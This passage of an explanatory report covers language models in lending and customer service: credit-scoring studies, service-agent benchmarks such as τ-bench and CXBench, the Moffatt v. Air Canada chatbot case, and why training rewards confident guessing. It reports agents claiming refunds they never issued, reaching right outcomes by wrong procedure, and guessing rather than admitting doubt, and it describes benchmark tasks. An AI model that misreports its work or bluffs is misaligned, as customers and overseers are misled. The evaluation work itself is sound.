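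One of the researchers' examples compares a labourer with one year in their job to a state employee with 13. Each had paid at least one instalment late, so they scored the same on a simple count of warning signs. Jev gave the labourer 0.52 for difficulty repaying and 0.36 for occupation, which makes a score of 0.187. The state employee's score was 0.010. The labourer later had payment difficulties.

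The researchers tested the system on real loans from Home Credit, a consumer lender, and Lending Club, a US online lender. They compared it with classifiers fitted to different numbers of past loans:

| Method | Past loans with known outcomes | AUC, Home Credit | AUC, Lending Club |
|---|---|---|---|
| JevRisk | 0 | 0.628 | 0.651 |
| Logistic regression | 300 | 0.587 | 0.594 |
| Logistic regression | 1,000 | 0.640 | 0.629 |
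| Logistic regression | 3,000 | 0.673 | 0.653 |
| TabPFN | 1,000 | 0.628 | 0.630 |
| TabPFN | 3,000 | 0.664 | 0.656 |

JevRisk beat every classifier when the classifiers were fitted to 300 past loans. At 1,000 loans, it was statistically tied with the best classifiers on Home Credit and ahead of them on Lending Club. On Home Credit, logistic regression and TabPFN, a model built for tables, overtook it at 3,000 loans. On Lending Club, TabPFN overtook it at 10,000 loans, and the other classifiers did so only when fitted to all 262,992 available loans.

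This is an advantage for a new lender or a new type of loan, because repayment outcomes take months or years to arrive. Scoring all 307,511 Home Credit applicants also costs only about $15. But an AUC of 0.63 or 0.65 indicates a weak ranking, and the lender would still need known outcomes to check that the system works on its own customers. Yang and colleagues did not test for bias across protected groups, which is important because the score depends so heavily on occupation.

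JevRisk also depends on the warning signs calculated by ordinary code. Without them, its AUC on Home Credit fell from 0.628 to 0.611. The researchers report that Jev becomes less accurate when it has to add up long records itself. A general-purpose model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 0.617 on Home Credit in the same set-up but only 0.605 on Lending Club.

Research on other kinds of tables has found a similar pattern. According to *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised and general-purpose models, language models have a clear advantage only when labelled examples are extremely scarce. With more examples, classifiers made of decision trees outperform them and use much less computing power.

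### Foundation models built for tables

Lenders with little data can also use a tabular foundation model, which developers train on a very large number of tables, many of them synthetic, so that it learns patterns common to tables in general. The lender gives the model past borrowers with known outcomes and the details of new applicants, and it predicts the new outcomes without refitting. It is not a language model, because it works on columns of numbers and categories rather than prose. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) concludes that such purpose-built models excel at the kind of task for which language models are unsuited.

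Baesens and colleagues compared 33 methods on 14 credit default datasets, including the Taiwanese card data. The best tabular foundation model, TabPFN-3, had an average AUC of 0.764 without any tuning. CatBoost, the best conventional classifier, reached 0.750 even though the researchers had tuned it to each dataset.

TabPFN-3 had a larger lead over CatBoost when data were scarce. With 750 borrowers, TabPFN-3 scored 0.700 and CatBoost 0.677. With 30,000, the scores were 0.763 and 0.754. The lead also grew, from about 0.012 to 0.035, as the researchers reduced the default rate from 15% to 0.25%.

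Baesens and colleagues did not test any language models, but they found that version 2 of TabPFN, which Yang and colleagues compared with JevRisk, ranked only in the middle of the 33 methods. A newer version would probably have needed fewer past loans to match JevRisk. But every tabular foundation model needs some past outcomes, so a language model may still be useful to a lender that has none.

### Whether the probabilities are right

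A model can rank borrowers well and still misjudge their probability of default. TabPFN-3 underestimated the average default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was almost exactly right. If a lender loses 60% of the principal on each default, an error of that size leaves about $85 of expected losses out of the price of every $10,000 lent. The lender can correct the probabilities by comparing them with actual default rates, but this again requires data on past outcomes.

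There is less evidence about the probabilities language models give. Datta and Prahallad did not report whether Sonnet 5's numbers matched actual default rates. Lenders cannot use JevRisk's score as it stands to price a loan, because Yang and colleagues intend the score, which is the product of Jev's two answers, only as a ranking.

A language model can be far off when predicting how many loans will fail. In an early experiment reported in *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models*, Yang (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to predict the outcomes of 10,000 Lending Club loans, 12.3% of which had failed. The model predicted that 1.7% would fail when told to answer as the borrower, and 36.1% when given the same facts but told to answer as a credit expert. Adding Lending Club's average figures, including its overall failure rate, lowered the expert prediction only to 27.6%.

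GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and current models would probably make better use of a failure rate stated in the prompt. But they still can't tell from an applicant's file how often similar borrowers default with this lender.

### What text adds to a credit file

In most of these comparisons, the language model and the classifier were given nearly the same facts. A language model should be more useful when the file contains something a classifier cannot read, such as a loan officer's notes on a business with no credit history.

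In *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied 2,460 small-business loans from a Chinese bank. Loan officers had visited the businesses and written short assessments. The researchers asked ChatGPT to rewrite each assessment as a list of reasons why the borrower might or might not repay. They then converted the text into numbers with BERT, a small text model, and fitted classifiers to these numbers and the structured data.

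A classifier using only the structured data had an AUC of 0.616. Adding the officers' notes raised it to 0.667, and adding ChatGPT's versions of the notes instead raised it to 0.710. Most of the benefit came from the reasons why a borrower might default, which alone gave an AUC of 0.706, compared with 0.662 for the reasons in the borrower's favour.

A second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, gave the opposite result. It reflects how many of the flagged borrowers default, and it was 0.203 with the officers' notes and 0.099 with ChatGPT's. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT softened the language and so hid some differences between risky and safe borrowers. However, ChatGPT's versions did better when the researchers simulated refusing between 70 and 165 of the riskiest borrowers.

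The sample is too small to settle the question. Only 60 of the borrowers defaulted, and about 18 of them were in the test set. Moving one defaulter from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change the AUC by about 0.056 (1 ÷ 18), which is more than the difference between the officers' notes and ChatGPT's. The loans also date from 2008 and 2009, and the version of ChatGPT dates from February 2023.

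There is better evidence that the officers' notes themselves are useful. In *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 4,172 loans to small agricultural businesses. Adding loan officers' assessments to the structured data raised the AUC from 0.609 to 0.681. Adding local weather data instead raised it to 0.697, and combining all three sources raised it to 0.747.

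These two studies support using text in lending, but they do not show that a prompted language model can make lending decisions. Classifiers fitted to repayment outcomes made all the predictions, and the useful text came from notes by loan officers who had met the borrowers. A lender that replaced its loan officers with a language model would lose those notes.

Turning structured records into prose does not have the same benefit. In *LendNova*, Shamsi, Novokmet and colleagues (2026) translated the coded credit bureau records of about one million Canadians into plain English, which added no information to the records. They then fitted FinBERT, a text model trained on financial documents, to the outcomes. After six versions, the system's AUC was still 3.63% below that of the bureau's own credit score, which was about 0.8. The researchers, most of whom work at the financial company Wealthsimple,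 argue that the system could still save money because lenders would no longer have to buy the bureau's summary data.

Documents can also supply new numbers. *AI-BAAM* (2025) used logistic regression to score small Malaysian firms on data from their bank statements. The bank data separated good accounts from bad ones about three times as widely as the application forms did, and combining the two worked better still. This resembles the division of labour that Filimonov proposes for insurance.

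### Applicants whom lenders refused

The loan and card datasets described here record repayment only for people who received credit, so the test scores measure how well a model ranks people a lender had already accepted.

People who were given loans can be a misleading sample of those who apply. Suppose a lender usually refuses students with no credit history but accepts a few whose parents guarantee the loan, and the dataset does not record the guarantees. Most of the students in the data will have repaid. A classifier fitted to this data may rate students as safe borrowers and approve others who have no guarantor. Baesens and colleagues list this kind of selection among the reasons a pretrained model may also make wrong predictions about a particular lender's applicants.

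A language model that has never seen the lender's data does not learn this particular mistake, but the test cannot show whether its judgement is any better. This matters most for applicants with thin credit files, for whom text and general knowledge seem most likely to help. Lenders have refused many of them in the past, and those they accepted probably had something else in their favour. Statistical methods known as reject inference estimate how refused applicants would have repaid, but they rely on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. To find out directly, a lender would have to approve a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and accept the losses.

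## Do customer service agents follow the company's rules?

On several tests from 2026, the best language models handled about 80% of simulated service requests correctly, and about half on a harder banking test. Scores fell much further when a test also required every disclosure and confirmation that regulations call for. These tests can be more direct than tests of underwriting, because a breach of a refund policy is visible as soon as the conversation ends, while a loan default may take years to appear.

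Customer service decisions are usually smaller than those of an adjuster or underwriter, but the agent often carries them out itself, by issuing a refund or changing a booking. If it checks identity carelessly, it can give a stranger access to someone's account.

### One task from τ-bench

The best-known test of customer service agents is τ-bench, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built at Sierra, a company that makes such agents. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. One language model plays the customer and another is the agent under test. The agent receives a written policy and software tools for reading and changing the company's database. It cannot see the instructions given to the customer model, so it must ask what the customer wants.

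In one retail task, the simulated customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. Her instructions describe her as in debt, sad and "very brief".

The agent has to identify the customer, open her order and look up the prices of the other beds and chairs. It also has to notice that the policy lets customers return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so she has to choose between the two. Returning the bottle saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64, so the agent should tell her both figures, get her confirmation and return the bottle. If it processed the exchange first, the rule would block the return, and she would be $12.40 worse off.

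The agent passes only if its replies contain both "54.04" and "41.64" and the final database exactly matches the reference version, in which the bottle's return is the only change. The rest of the conversation doesn't affect the score. This automatic scoring is inexpensive and objective, but it misses some violations. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could break the policy by returning the bottle without asking for confirmation and still pass.

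### pass^k, or succeeding every time

A company receives the same kind of request thousands of times, so it needs to know whether an agent that succeeds once will succeed again. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for this called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k separate attempts. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

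pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The benchmark then averages this over all tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of four attempts. There are six possible pairs of attempts, and both attempts succeed in three of them, so pass^2 is 50%.

If an agent has an independent 90% chance of success on every attempt, its chance of completing a task eight times in a row (pass^8) is 0.9^8, or about 43%. An agent that always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth has the same 90% average, but its pass^8 is 90% instead of 43%. The second agent is much easier to manage because its failures are predictable.

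### The 2024 scores

GPT-4o, the best model in the original tests, completed 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. GPT-3.5 completed 20.0% and 10.8%. GPT-4o's average chance of completing the same retail task in all eight attempts (pass^8) was low, at just under 25%. It would have been about 2% if GPT-4o had had the same 61.2% chance on every task, so the model was more reliable on some tasks than on others.

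Yao and colleagues read 36 of GPT-4o's failed retail conversations. In 55% of them, the agent gave the customer wrong or incomplete information, or chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, such as which lamp to send. In 25%, it took the wrong kind of action, usually because it misunderstood a rule. In the other 19%, it completed only part of what the customer asked for.

Without the policy in its instructions, GPT-4o scored only 4.4 points lower on the retail tasks, which suggests that it had mostly been relying on common sense about how shops work. On the airline tasks, where the rules on baggage, fares and membership tiers are harder to guess, its score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. An agent's good results at a company with ordinary rules may therefore not carry over to a company with unusual ones.

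### Errors in the answer keys

The early airline scores were too low because many of the tasks were faulty. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked every task in both domains. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that 24 of the 50 airline tasks had errors.

In one airline task, the policy allowed compensation for a delay only after the customer had changed or cancelled the booking. The customer wanted to do neither, but the answer key required the agent to issue a $150 certificate. In a retail task, the answer key required the agent to exchange an item for an identical one, which the policy forbids. Other tasks left out information the agent needed. One customer asked to pay with "the credit card" but had two on file, and the benchmark accepted only one.

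Cuadron and colleagues estimate that such problems limited scores to roughly 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail tasks. They corrected the answer keys, added missing details to the customers' instructions, and ran three models on both versions:

| Model | Airline, original (%) | Airline, corrected (%) | Retail, original (%) | Retail, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 45.3 | 78.9 | 77.1 | 81.4 |
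| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3 | 58.5 | 64.3 | 66.9 |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first on the airline test, and its score rose by almost 34 points, without any change to the model. Some of the increase may come from the clearer instructions, which real customers do not always give. Even so, anyone who chose a model by the original airline scores would have picked the wrong one.

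Answer keys that contradict the policy can also reward bad behaviour. To pass, an agent would have had to break the airline's rules by handing out the $150 certificate. If developers train or select models on such a test, they may end up with agents that are too generous with the company's money.

No model came close to 100% after the corrections. On Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a public leaderboard that uses all 50 tasks, the best agent scores 58.8%. On Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which leaves out the 24 faulty tasks, the best score is 83.1%. The faulty tasks accounted for most of the gap to a perfect score, but the best agent still fails about one attempt in six on tasks with no known fault.

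Later service tests have had similar problems, though apparently fewer. τ²-bench, the 2025 successor, initially reused the old airline and retail tasks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer cancels two bookings and asks what the others cost. The agent correctly answered $708 but was marked wrong because the answer key listed $1,628, which included the cancelled bookings. The newer telecom tasks look sounder. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found no major faults and five minor ones in 114 tasks. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which simulates emotional customers, reports that its developers reviewed its 580 tasks by hand before release and corrected 101 of them.

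### The latest scores on τ²-bench and τ³-Banking

τ²-bench covers airlines, retail and telecoms. As *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes these domains, each task requires the agent either to carry out a permitted change or to refuse a request that the policy forbids. In the telecom tasks, the customer has to perform some of the steps, and the agent can only guide them.

On November 20, 2026, GPT-5.1 ranked first with 80.0% on the *τ²-Bench: Airline* leaderboard run by OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to different model providers. OpenRouter uses the test to compare providers, not to find the most capable model, and GPT-5.1 is several releases behind OpenAI's best. The score is not directly comparable with GPT-4o's 35.2% in 2024 because later versions of the benchmark fixed task specifications, as *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) notes.

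Scores are much lower on τ³-Banking, in which the agent handles requests for a financial technology company. The agent has to find the relevant rules in a large, disorganised collection of documents instead of a single policy document, then carry out several steps in the right order. Qwen3.8 Max leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* leaderboard with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%.

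That ranking may not include the best models. According to a post reproduced by The Code, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced τ³-Banking with another test in its main index. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the revised index. The banking score still matters to companies because many of them keep their rules in this kind of scattered collection. An agent that follows a short policy well may fail because it never finds the relevant page.

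### The right result by the right procedure

An agent can leave the database in the right state and still mislead the customer or skip a required step. It can also describe a refund it never issued. Two tests from October 2026 check for these failures.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 systems on 555 tasks from nine areas of business. Each task has its own list of checks, and the agent has to pass all of them. The checks can cover the actions the agent took, the details it entered, the order of its steps, what it told the customer, the final records, and anything it was forbidden to do or change.

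In one example, the agent charged a customer twice for a $15.50 purchase. Its reply was fine, and it had taken the expected actions in the right order. The error appeared only in the check of the final records, where the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest, at 83.6%, and the weakest two systems scored 64.3%. Eight systems scored between 80.7% and 83.6%, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For the four systems that Banerjee and colleagues examined in detail, judging only the agent's replies would have raised the scores by 10.5 to 11 points. In roughly one task in ten, the agent gave the customer a satisfactory answer but did the work behind it incorrectly or incompletely. A company would miss these cases if it rated its agent by reading chat transcripts or by surveying customers straight after the chat.

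Customer support was the hardest of the nine areas for every system. The average score was 56%. Muse Glimmer 30B scored highest, at 68%, but ranked only 12th overall, so an overall score is a poor guide to which system will handle support best.

Banerjee and colleagues ran the whole test three times. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 85.5%, and its pass^3, the share of tasks it passed in all three runs, was 78.2%. If it had been equally likely to fail every task, pass^3 would have been about 63%, so its failures were concentrated in certain tasks.

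Agents rarely did what the rules prohibited. In the 165 tasks with an explicit prohibition, they respected it in 91.2% of attempts but completed the whole task correctly in only 66.8%. Most failures in these tasks came from not doing the permitted work properly. The 91.2% figure is somewhat inflated, because an agent that does nothing breaks no prohibition.

The researchers work at Salesforce, which sells customer service software and agents. They published results for competing models and made the tasks public, so other researchers can check the findings. The records and customers are synthetic, and the test does not include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

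The results are much worse in *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of 120 tasks from banking, telecoms, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. Its procedural requirements come mainly from US regulations. Seven models reached the right outcome in 69.3% of attempts, but did so by the required procedure in only 13.8%.

In one task, a customer tells their bank about an unauthorised payment. Under Regulation E, a US rule, a bank that wants the complaint confirmed in writing has to say so at the time and give the address. Two agents can file identical disputes and leave the database in the same state, but if one of them omits this notice, the customer will not know that they still have to write.

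The gap between reaching the right outcome and doing so by the correct procedure was widest in banking and government benefits. In banking, the agents reached the right outcome in 94.3% of attempts, but they did so by the correct procedure in only 5.7%. Taking procedure into account also changed how the models ranked. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash both reached the right outcome in 77.5% of attempts, but GLM-5.1 also followed the correct procedure in 21.7% of attempts and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 13.3%.

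The 13.8% figure depends heavily on the judgments of another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which checked the requirements that ordinary code could not. Of the 466 attempts rejected for following the wrong procedure despite reaching the right outcome, 329 were rejected on its judgments alone. Failing a single requirement, however minor, was enough for an attempt to be rejected.

Some evidence suggests that the judge was not too strict. An expert reviewed 120 conversations and agreed with the judge in 88% of them about whether the agent had followed the procedure. The expert agreed 95% of the time when the judge found a violation but only 70% of the time when it found none, so the judge was, if anything, slightly lenient. However, the researchers had used the same conversations to refine the judge, and the expert was a software engineer, not a compliance lawyer. Replacing the judge with GPT-6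 Astra changed the overall result by less than one percentage point.

The models in this test are also relatively weak. The strongest OpenAI model among them is GPT-5.4, and GPT-4o mini, which scored 2.5%, dates from 2024. The gap between outcome and procedure is more robust than the exact rate, because it appeared in all seven models and *CRM-Agent-Bench* found a smaller gap in stronger models.

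### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In the best-known legal case about a service chatbot, the chatbot misstated the company's policy. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The website's chatbot said that a customer who had already travelled could still get the reduced bereavement fare by applying within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduced fare within the 90 days.

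Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow requests for bereavement fares after travel. The chatbot's message had linked to a page with this rule. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the website. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the website and that customers had no reason to know that one part was accurate and another was not.

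Moffatt won a claim of negligent misrepresentation in February 2024. Air Canada owed its customer a duty to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate, but did not do so. Moffatt reasonably relied on the chatbot and lost money as a result. The tribunal awarded CA$650.88 in damages, or CA$812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada also cited its contract with passengers in its defence, but did not supply the relevant part.

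The tribunal's reasoning does not depend on the technology, so it would apply equally to a language model that invented a policy. The decision does not establish that the chatbot was a language model. The conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the system worked. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts.

An error like this would also be easy to miss in testing. The chatbot changed no records, so comparing databases would have found nothing wrong. τ-bench checks that replies contain certain required facts, but not that the rest of each reply is true.

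### Deployments that companies cut back

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologised to the employees, and admitted it had not adequately considered all the relevant factors when it decided the jobs were unnecessary.

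The dispute was about how much work the bot had taken over, not whether it gave wrong answers. The bank had overestimated how many staff it could do without, which can happen even with an accurate bot if the calls it cannot handle take the most time. The bank continued to use AI after the reversal.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is a more ambiguous case. In February 2024, it reported that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. It said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, that customers were as satisfied as with human staff, and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so customers could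 always reach a human.

Klarna added human staff but kept its AI assistant, which still handled most of the routine work, although people often cite the company as one that abandoned AI. In November 2025 it reported that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than at the start, and had saved about $60 million. All of these figures come from Klarna, which was preparing to go public for much of this period and had reason to present itself as efficient. It has not published the assistant's error rate.

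### Assisting staff and replacing them

The strongest favourable evidence comes from a setting where the model advised human agents and did not talk to customers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a company that sells business software. The company introduced an assistant based on GPT-3 in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. The assistant suggested replies during chats, and agents could use, edit or ignore them.

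Agents who used the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and did better work, and agents with two months' experience who used the assistant performed as well as unassisted agents with more than six. The model was trained on conversations handled by the company's best agents, so newcomers may have picked up their methods by using it. The most skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work declined slightly.

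This is good evidence because it covers thousands of real workers and measures their output objectively. GPT-3 is also far weaker than current models, so the average benefit could now be larger. But the company did not assign the assistant at random, and a case may count as resolved even when the customer has accepted an answer that misapplies the policy.

The study also cannot show how the model would have done alone, because the human agents ignored most of its suggestions, possibly including the worst. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an AI agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own, because nobody catches its errors before they affect the customer.

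Good evidence is scarcer for chatbots that deal with customers directly. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised experiments with millions of users of an online retail platform, which added generative AI to seven parts of its service. The effect on sales ranged from zero to a 16.3% increase, which came from a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought.

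The random assignment makes it likely that the chatbot caused the extra sales. The experiment shows that customers will use a chatbot and act on what it tells them, which is valuable when the answers are right. But higher sales do not show that the answers were accurate. Moffatt also bought tickets after talking to a chatbot, and that conversation would have been a success if measured by sales.

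## Why is a fluent, confident answer weak evidence of a sound decision?

Jake Moffatt could not have told from the wording of Air Canada's chatbot that the refund rule it described did not exist. When an employee writes a clear, specific letter about a claim, that is some evidence that they read the file, because the letter would be hard to write without reading it. A language model can write an equally clear letter whether or not it has the facts right. Developers train it on text until it is fluent, and the tests they use to compare models mostly reward an answer over an admission of doubt. Any reasons the model gives for a decision are also generated text and may not describe what produced the decision.

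### How training produces plausible errors

A developer first trains a model to reproduce the patterns in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this stage would lead to false statements even if every sentence in the collection were true. A model rarely misspells words, because spelling follows patterns and the same words appear so often in the text. But birthdays follow no pattern, so if the text mentions someone's birthday once or never, the model can learn that the answer should be a date but has little basis for choosing which one.

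In May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Their proof compares writing a statement with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Anyone can turn a language model into such a judge by checking whether it assigns the statement a probability above some cut-off. If the judge often cannot tell valid statements from errors, the model will also write errors. Roughly,

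error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging

For facts that follow no pattern, a model's minimum error rate is about the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This estimate assumes that there are many more possible wrong answers than right ones and that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text.

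Insurance and lending involve many facts that apply to only one customer or company, such as the excess on a policy or an insurer's own exclusion. A model does not need to have learned these facts in training if the policy is in its prompt. But if the company's software retrieves the wrong page or leaves out an amendment, the model can still produce a made-up clause that reads like a real one.

### Why later training leaves the guesses in

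After pretraining, developers could train a model to admit doubt, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with only a 10% chance of being right earns an average of 0.1 points by guessing and nothing by declining to answer, so it scores best by always guessing. Developers who tune their models to score well on these tests will tend to produce models that guess.

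"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten widely used tests, nine of which grade answers simply as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but under its marking instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

They propose a different scoring rule. The test tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

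p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 points:

| Chance of being right | Expected score, right-or-wrong grading | Expected score, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −4.0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | −1.0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.5 |

An insurer can use the same arithmetic to choose which claims a model should decide alone. Suppose each correct automatic decision saves $20 of staff time and each wrong one costs $180 to fix. A mistake then costs nine times what a correct decision saves, so the model should decide only when its chance of being right is above 90%. If a wrongful denial costs $1,980, including the customer's loss, it costs 99 times the saving, and the threshold for denials rises to 99%. The insurer can apply these thresholds only if it knows the model's chance of being right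 on each claim.

A version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The paper shows that guessing is the best strategy on a right-or-wrong test, but it does not measure how much of the guessing in real models comes from such tests. Most of the researchers work at OpenAI, which has some interest in attributing the problem to tests the whole field uses. However, a developer can penalise wrong guesses in its own training without waiting for the tests to change.

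The researchers also argue that models need not invent facts, since a model that looked up a fixed set of answers and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never do so. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions cannot be answered. When someone applies for a loan, for example, nobody can know whether they will repay it. A sound answer is therefore a probability, because the applicant's file cannot support a confident "yes" or "no".

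Models showed the same tendency to answer in the South Korean test of cancer drug reimbursement, where they often gave a verdict even though a necessary fact was missing. The test cannot show whether their training caused this, but we would expect this result if it did.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. The original version, described in the paper *AA-Omniscience*, had 6,000 questions on business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A language model wrote them from academic and industry sources. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which dropped questions that had become too easy and corrected faulty ones.

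*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports guessing rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra also had the second-highest share of correct answers, after Claude Fable 5.2, so a model can answer many questions correctly and still guess often when it doesn't have the answer.

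These percentages are easy to misread. The firm calls the measure a "hallucination rate" and, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines it as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question the model answered correctly. When GPT-6.2 Astra failed to give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time and otherwise declined or answered only in part. The 59% is therefore not the share of all its answers that were wrong.

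The table gives three models' published results per 100 questions. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy is calculated from its guessing rate and its net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong). The last column applies the nine-point penalty. Figures are rounded.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Net score | Score with a penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 | about 30 |
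| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 54 | about 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 48 | about −90 |

Opus 5.5 answers the most questions correctly, so it would rank first on a test graded only on accuracy. But about one in five of its definite answers is wrong (17 of 82), compared with about one in 25 for Argon. If a wrong answer loses nine times as many points as a right one earns, the ranking reverses. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Opus 5.5, because nobody told the models about such a large penalty, and it might have declined more questions if it had been told.

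In *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), Grok 4 and GPT-5 each answered 39% of questions correctly. Of the remaining questions, Grok 4 guessed wrong on 64% and GPT-5 on 81%. Grok 4 therefore gave wrong answers to about 39% of all questions and GPT-5 to about 49%, even though their accuracy scores were the same.

A low guessing rate does not by itself make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on the version of the test in use in September 2026.

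The test is also fairly weak evidence of how well a model decides individual cases. It measures what a model can recall from training, whereas a model assisting an adjuster is normally given the claim file and the policy. Artificial Analysis has a separate Decision Index, which includes judgments about documents such as résumés, receipts and invoices. AA-Omniscience is more relevant when a customer asks a chatbot a general question about insurance law, or when the file is incomplete and the model fills the gap from memory.

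The way companies choose models may be starting to change the incentive to guess. Artificial Analysis says its main index, which many people use to compare models, now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to not guessing. A developer can therefore gain a little by teaching its model to decline to answer, though it still gains more from correct answers.

### Calibration and confidence ranking

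A company could tolerate a model that is often wrong if the model's confidence showed when to distrust it. This requires two separate properties.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. Kalai and colleagues compare it to weather forecasting, where a forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Confidence ranking is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones.

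Suppose three models each decide 100 claims and get 80 right. The insurer has enough staff to review the 20 claims the model is least confident about.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 80% on every claim | 95% on 80 claims, 20% on the other 20 | 99% on the 80 it got right, 97% on the 20 it got wrong |
| Right answers at each level | 80 of 100 | 76 of 80, and 4 of 20 | 80 of 80, and 0 of 20 |
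| Well calibrated? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Errors the review would reach | About 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| AUC of its confidence | 0.5 | 0.875 | 1 |

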